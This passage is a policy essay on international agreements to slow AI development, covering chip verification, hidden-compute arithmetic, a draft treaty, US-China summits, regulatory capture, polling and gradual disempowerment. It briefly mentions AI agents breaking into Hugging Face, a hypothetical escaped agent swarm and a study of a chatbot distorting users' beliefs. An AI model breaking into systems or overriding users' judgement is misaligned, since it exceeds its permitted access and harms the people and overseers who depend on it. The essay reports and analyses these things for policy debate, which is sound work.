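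The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks contributors whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. It probably can when companies exchange test methods or warn each other about accidents. A joint delay carries a much greater antitrust risk, and a legal limit such as Amodei's proposed waiting period would be the cleanest solution.

### What inspectors could count

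Competition law doesn't stop governments from making agreements with each other, but states have a harder time checking compliance. An American company can rely on American courts to enforce a limit on its rivals, while the United States and China would each want to verify the other's compliance themselves.

Chips are the easiest thing to count. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips sold outside China, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Carlsmith considers this narrow supply chain a significant source of leverage. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. They would also need access to China's chip factories.

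Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 115,000 American homes. Satellites can see the cooling equipment and power lines. But 1,000 chips need only 1.4 megawatts and could go unnoticed in an ordinary factory.

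Nobody has a reliable count of the chips already sold. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A treaty would have to begin with each side declaring which chips it owns, and neither could be sure that the other's list was complete.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed that chips should occasionally save copies of the weights they are training. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training to check the developer's records. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer secretly used 1% of its declared chips for banned training and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least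 one chip used for that training (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). However, this works only for chips that inspectors know about.

### How hidden progress shortens an agreement

Better algorithms are much harder to detect than chips, because a researcher can develop one in an office and carry it out on a memory stick. A cheater with the latest algorithms can also do more with hidden chips every year, which is why Carlsmith doubts that a strict ban could last for decades.

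A simple example shows how fast the hidden chips gain. Suppose a treaty caps the compute that each country may use for training, and one country hides chips worth 5% of the cap. If algorithms double the value of compute every year, the hidden chips are worth 10% of the original cap after one year, 20% after two and 40% after three. They match the original cap after about 4.3 years. The general formula is

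years = log(1 ÷ hidden share) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 5% hidden | 1% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 11.4 years | 17.6 years |
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |

The bottom row uses the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the past decade. Progress might be slower under a treaty, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. Slower progress extends the agreement more than finding more hidden chips. With a yearly doubling, finding four-fifths of the hidden chips adds 2.3 years to the agreement, while slowing progress from 2 times a year to 1.3 times adds about seven years.

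Countries that obey the treaty would benefit from better algorithms too, so a fixed cap on compute wouldn't stop capabilities from rising. To stop that, the parties would have to halve the cap every year. After 4.3 years the cap would be 5% of its original size, and the cheater's hidden chips would provide as much compute as the honest country was allowed to use.

Inspectors could interview researchers, reward whistleblowers and use spies. A secret project is easier to expose when hundreds of people work on it, because any of them might talk. But as AI takes over more of the research, a government will need fewer people to run such a project.

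### Why stopping is simpler than approving the next step

An agreement could simply halt progress, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting", or let developers take a further step once somebody has shown that the step is safe, which he calls "green-lighting". To enforce a halt, inspectors only need to confirm that nobody is training above the limit. To approve a step, they need to examine a new model, judge whether its safeguards are good enough and persuade governments that distrust each other to accept their judgment.

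Examining models could reveal secrets. Carlsmith thinks it would be hard, though perhaps not impossible, for an international body to approve models without the participating countries sharing their algorithms. American officials would hesitate to show Chinese inspectors how the best American model works, and vice versa. If every country did share its algorithms, this could lead to the concentration of power that Carlsmith fears.

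The parties could stop first and work out the approvals later, but Carlsmith warns that this may not leave much time. If hidden progress limits a halt to about four years, the parties will have to decide in that time what may come next, and they can decide well only if they do safety research during the halt. As a compromise, each country could examine its own models using tests that both have agreed on, while foreign inspectors confirm only that the tests took place. That would protect more secrets, but each government would be judging its own companies.

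### A complete treaty draft

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. It is mostly a design for red-lighting. A coalition led by the United States and China would:

- Ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, one-tenth of the threshold for the European Union's strictest rules.
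- Monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations.
- Require anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, roughly half a million dollars' worth, to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor.
- Ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

People could go on using existing models. The ban on research is the most intrusive part, but the limit on chips doesn't work for long without it. A cheater who kept just below the limit, running sixteen H100s at about 40% of their maximum speed, would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ calculations. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks.

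Amodei's plan is far less demanding. It has no fixed ceiling on compute, and American companies could start on it without China, whereas Scher and colleagues' plan needs China from the beginning. However, Amodei's plan relies on repeated approvals to proceed, which Carlsmith thinks are the hardest part of an agreement to arrange across borders. The institute's draft avoids most of those approvals by forbidding the work that would require them.

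Scher and colleagues think their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time, but they warn that progress in AI could weaken it and admit that the political will doesn't yet exist. The treaty would outlaw the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies and a kind of research that thousands of people now do for a living.

### What China has said

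Chinese officials have long supported international rules for AI, but on their own terms. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government called for AI to remain under human control and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security has since called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks".

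Beijing reacted coldly to Amodei's essay, in which he called for cooperation with China and for continued limits on its access to chips. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, also dismissed the essay.

None of these statements endorses a slower pace. Chinese leaders may fear losing control of AI as much as Americans do, and a US slowdown would help China catch up. But if both countries froze their capabilities today, China would be agreeing to stay behind, and the best-known American advocate of such an arrangement also wants to restrict China's supply of chips. A treaty that let China reach the cap before stopping would be easier for Beijing to accept but harder for Washington.

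### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua describes the accompanying trade consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. After the three-day summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, which some people compare to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

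The channel could still be useful, although neither government promised to limit anything it builds. If a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick warning could prevent a dangerous response. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

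The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference in wording hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty that restricted superintelligence would need a precise definition, which is one reason Scher and colleagues count calculations instead.

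On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

Accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. The financial news site BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety but discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety and for people to stay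 in control. The accounts are compatible if the guardrails are loose promises between two countries, but they are not good evidence of a binding limit.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved issues. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting. By Amodei's reasoning, tighter controls lengthen the American lead and give American companies more room to slow down. They also give China more reason to build its own chip industry, whose output would be much harder for foreign inspectors to count.

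## Who steers, and for whose benefit

Trump and Xi, or the founders of a leading company, could agree to slow AI down without consulting the people affected. Steering is effective if it changes what developers build or when. It is legitimate if those doing it have the right to decide, which usually means that the people affected can question, overrule or replace them.

### A wise decision by people who answer to no one

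The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished government for the people, which produces good results, from government by the people, in which they take part. Suppose the founders of an AI company hold most of its votes, correctly conclude that their next model is dangerous, and prevent a disaster by holding it back for a year. They would have steered AI for the people without giving the public any part in the decision.

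That matters even when the founders were right, because they will have to decide again. If they judge correctly nine times out of ten, they have a 35% chance of getting ten decisions in a row right. A second body that caught half of their mistakes and never overturned a good decision would raise that chance to 60%. The founders may also retire or change their minds, and the public could not require their successors to be as careful.

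Democracies leave important decisions to unelected people, such as the central bankers who set interest rates. But a legislature gave central bankers that job and can change their instructions, whereas the founders have their power because they started a company.

In the founders' defence, nobody needs permission to keep their own product off the market. Withholding a model mostly denies people a benefit, while releasing a dangerous one endangers people who never chose to use it, so the founders need public consent more when they release a model than when they wait. This is a good argument about a company's own models, but it doesn't cover a law or an agreement that stops other companies too, because the founders would then be helping to decide what everyone else may build.

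### When companies ask for rules

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or rule that should serve the public ends up serving the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves because it can keep competitors out. Suppose a rule earns four companies an extra $1 billion each and costs 300 million customers $20 each. The customers lose $6 billion in total, and the companies gain only $4 billion, but hardly any customers will spend a day fighting over $20. Companies can also capture a regulator without bribery if its officials depend on them for information or hope to work for them later.

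The big AI companies could gain from a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that it could delay stricter laws, such as the Sanders–Casar bill, and give companies time to earn back what they have spent. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could also hold back smaller rivals, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. The essay adds that a pause would be a convenient excuse if models stopped improving, but this suspicion is less plausible now because models have kept improving quickly.

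Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but puts commercial ambition first, because he is "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. A law requiring embedded evaluators, for instance, would make rivals do what Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects the company to revise any part of the plan that gets in its way.

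Karpf also expects companies to capture the evaluators. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that an evaluator at the next desk who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half for consulting. METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which weakens the comparison, but its staff could still hope for better-paid jobs at those companies.

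Karpf wants the government to make and enforce the rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

### How to judge a self-interested proposal

A proposal can be right even if it benefits whoever makes it. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them after opposing regulation for years. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, and historians disagree about how much that influenced its decision. The treaty that followed in 1987 worked, and the ozone layer is recovering.

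Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from its support for rules that would cost it a lot than from its support for rules that hurt only its rivals. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a company is sincere. Sincere and insincere companies would both back a rule that hurts only their rivals, so if this one does, the chance that it is sincere stays at 50%. But suppose a sincere company would back a costly rule half the time and an insincere one a tenth of the time. If this company backs the costly rule, the chance that it is sincere rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

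Anthropic's record is mixed by this test:

| What Amodei supports | Who would pay most | How much it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling chips to China | Chinese developers | Very little |
| Compulsory embedded evaluators | Rivals that have not admitted any | Little |
| Letting people sue companies that obeyed safety law | Every developer, including Anthropic | Something |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with AI research | Developers that rely most on AI for research, probably including Anthropic | More, though Anthropic is trying only 14 days itself |

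A company can also praise a costly rule without risk if it expects Congress to reject it, so the weaker bill that Anthropic circulated in October is better evidence of its position than Amodei's essays. However, Anthropic itself bore the cost of its six-week delay.

Karpf is right that Amodei should not have the last word on how fast AI develops. But that is a reason for Congress to write the rules, and Congress could still decide that a waiting period is a good idea.

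### A body that can stop everyone

A public authority that could stop dangerous AI projects would answer some of Karpf's objections, but it would need extensive powers to locate chips, enter private buildings and shut down projects. Whoever controlled it could stop rivals' projects and exempt their own. Carlsmith fears this concentration of power, and he thinks the risk is greater if the authority also lets some projects continue.

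The US government has already shown how quickly it can cut off access to a model. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) reports that in 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, access to its two most capable models. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. Even if the government had good reasons for the order, another government could use the same power to punish a company that criticised it.

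Fear of this kind of power has also prevented agreements. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work, with penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their monopoly. China has a similar reason to refuse a freeze on AI.

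Doing nothing may also concentrate power, if one company or country wins the race and nobody can stop it. A system of restraint therefore has to be strong enough to prevent that without giving the regulator the same power.

One safeguard is to divide the authority. Suppose three independent bodies decide which projects may proceed, and a single faction has a 10% chance of gaining control of each. If any one body could approve a project alone, the faction would have a 27% chance of being able to approve its own projects. If all three had to agree, that chance would fall to 0.1%, but the faction would have a 27% chance of being able to block everyone else's. Requiring two of the three to agree reduces both risks to 2.8%, provided the bodies remain independent, which they might not if the same president appointed all three.

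Time limits on a power help if the person using it can't extend them. An American president can renew a national emergency every year without Congress's approval, and presidents have kept the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 in force for more than 45 years. A halt to AI development could instead lapse after six months unless the legislature voted to continue it.

Companies should also be able to challenge an order before a court that hears both sides. The US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance normally hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, though officials often revised applications to satisfy the judges before a ruling.

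The authority could also publish each halt order, the votes for it and the evidence, leaving out only details that would help someone build the dangerous system. These checks take time, which the authority may not have if a swarm of AI agents has escaped. In that case, it could stop the agents immediately and defend the order in court within days.

### What Americans say they want

In a survey of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of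 competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

The summer's incidents seem to have changed these views little. In February, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure.

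For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters asked 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March whether AI development is "being led by people or organizations that represent your interests" (margin of error 3.3 points). Only 5% said yes, while 47% said no, up from 37% a year earlier, and 46% didn't know enough to say. In the same poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. But in the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than chose either one.

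These answers support pacing AI development more clearly than banning it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a YouGov (2026) survey conducted from 29 May to 1 June, only 22% agreed with Yudkowsky that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence.

People can also easily tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, because the question doesn't mention what they would give up if it slowed down. Someone who would accept a six-week delay might refuse to wait two years for a new cancer drug. More people are using AI even as they like it less. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used it for research, up from 37% a year earlier, while the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. All these polls surveyed only people in the United States, who make up about 4% of the world's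 population.

### An experiment in letting citizens write the rules

Citizens can help write the rules for AI as well as answer polls about it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles used to train it. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them.

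They used Polis, an online tool that groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups support. Weyl and colleagues describe how Taiwanese volunteers turned to such tools in 2014, after protesters against a trade deal with China occupied the parliament for three weeks. The government later adopted similar methods for public consultations.

Roughly speaking, the project scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group contains 70% of the participants and another 30%:

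| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Statement B | 65% | 60% | 63.5% | 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but B gets the higher score because both groups can live with it.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The two performed about equally well at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's version showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories, such as age and religion.

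Anthropic adopted very little from the experiment. In March 2024 it added one principle, on respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a much longer one, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. It has not announced another public vote.

The experiment showed that ordinary people can write usable rules for a model's behaviour. But Anthropic decided what to ask and what to keep, and it never asked them whether it should build the next model or how soon. Ireland gave such a process more influence. After 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended changing the country's abortion law in 2017, the government held a referendum the next year, and voters approved the change. A similar assembly could hear evidence for and against Amodei's waiting period and send its recommendation to Congress for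 a vote.

### How people could lose their say without a takeover

The public could also lose its influence without anyone deliberately taking it away. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. AI could gradually remove those needs.

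Companies pay people because they need their work, and people spend their wages on things they want. For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A company that insists on keeping human workers loses business to those that don't.

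In 2024 more than 80% of US federal revenue came from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls, which gave the government a financial reason to want an educated and productive population. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to want one. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is an encouraging exception, probably because it was a well-run democracy before it found oil.

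Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that check. They would also make protest less effective, since a government could predict and prevent demonstrations.

Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce and pass on most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could keep spreading even as it ruins the people who believe it.

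These changes could reinforce one another. If people lose their wages, the state can support them, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs them. Solving alignment in the usual sense would not be enough to prevent this, because it can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. A pause would not be enough either, unless people used it to change their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete plan for preventing it, but they suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes.

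*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how gradual disempowerment might look inside an institution that treats human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. Suppose an AI system decides each benefit claim in a second, and a human review costs $15. If reviewers correct 1% of decisions, each correction costs $1,500, and a manager short of money will cut the reviews. After a few years, nobody on the staff will know how to do them.

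*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, offers some early evidence from individual users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the model might distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's own judgement. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly, so training on their approval could make the problem worse. However, a few people letting a chatbot write their messages is much less serious than a society losing control of its government.

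### Whether anyone would let it happen

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that people would still own the companies, chips and land, so they would receive the income even if nobody earned wages. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned. He thinks it is more likely that a few people will hold most of the power, and he guesses that all humans losing control despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely.

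This correction is reasonable, but it would not comfort most people. The richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. People with no shares and no job would depend on a government with little need to listen to them, or on the generosity of those who had shares or jobs.

Davidson also doubts that the heads of governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power, since truthful AI advisers could warn them and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Formal power can fade, as it did for Britain's kings, who still sign every law but no longer decide which laws pass. But those kings lost their power after a civil war and several revolutions, so they are a poor example of leaders losing power without noticing.

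In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit replies to a related hope, that a healthy institution will correct a failing one. States can regulate the economy, and culture can influence states, but all three would need people less at the same time. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) questions the assumption by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people fairly well today. If they don't, people have fewer working ways to correct them than the argument supposes. That would make the problem more urgent and mean that AI is not its only cause.

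Jedlička expects people to resist, and objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only changes that reinforce each other. He notes that many of the workers at risk from AI are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to develop differently because their institutions differ, so a loss of control in one need not spread to all three.

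History suggests that resistance is likely but may fail. The Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811, faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood screenwriters did better in 2023, when a 148-day strike won them limits on how studios may use AI.

Davidson suggests dealing with much of the problem only when it appears, because people will then understand it better and have powerful AI to help. But the screenwriters won protections because the studios still needed their work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers and voters can demand such protections more effectively now than after AI has replaced them.
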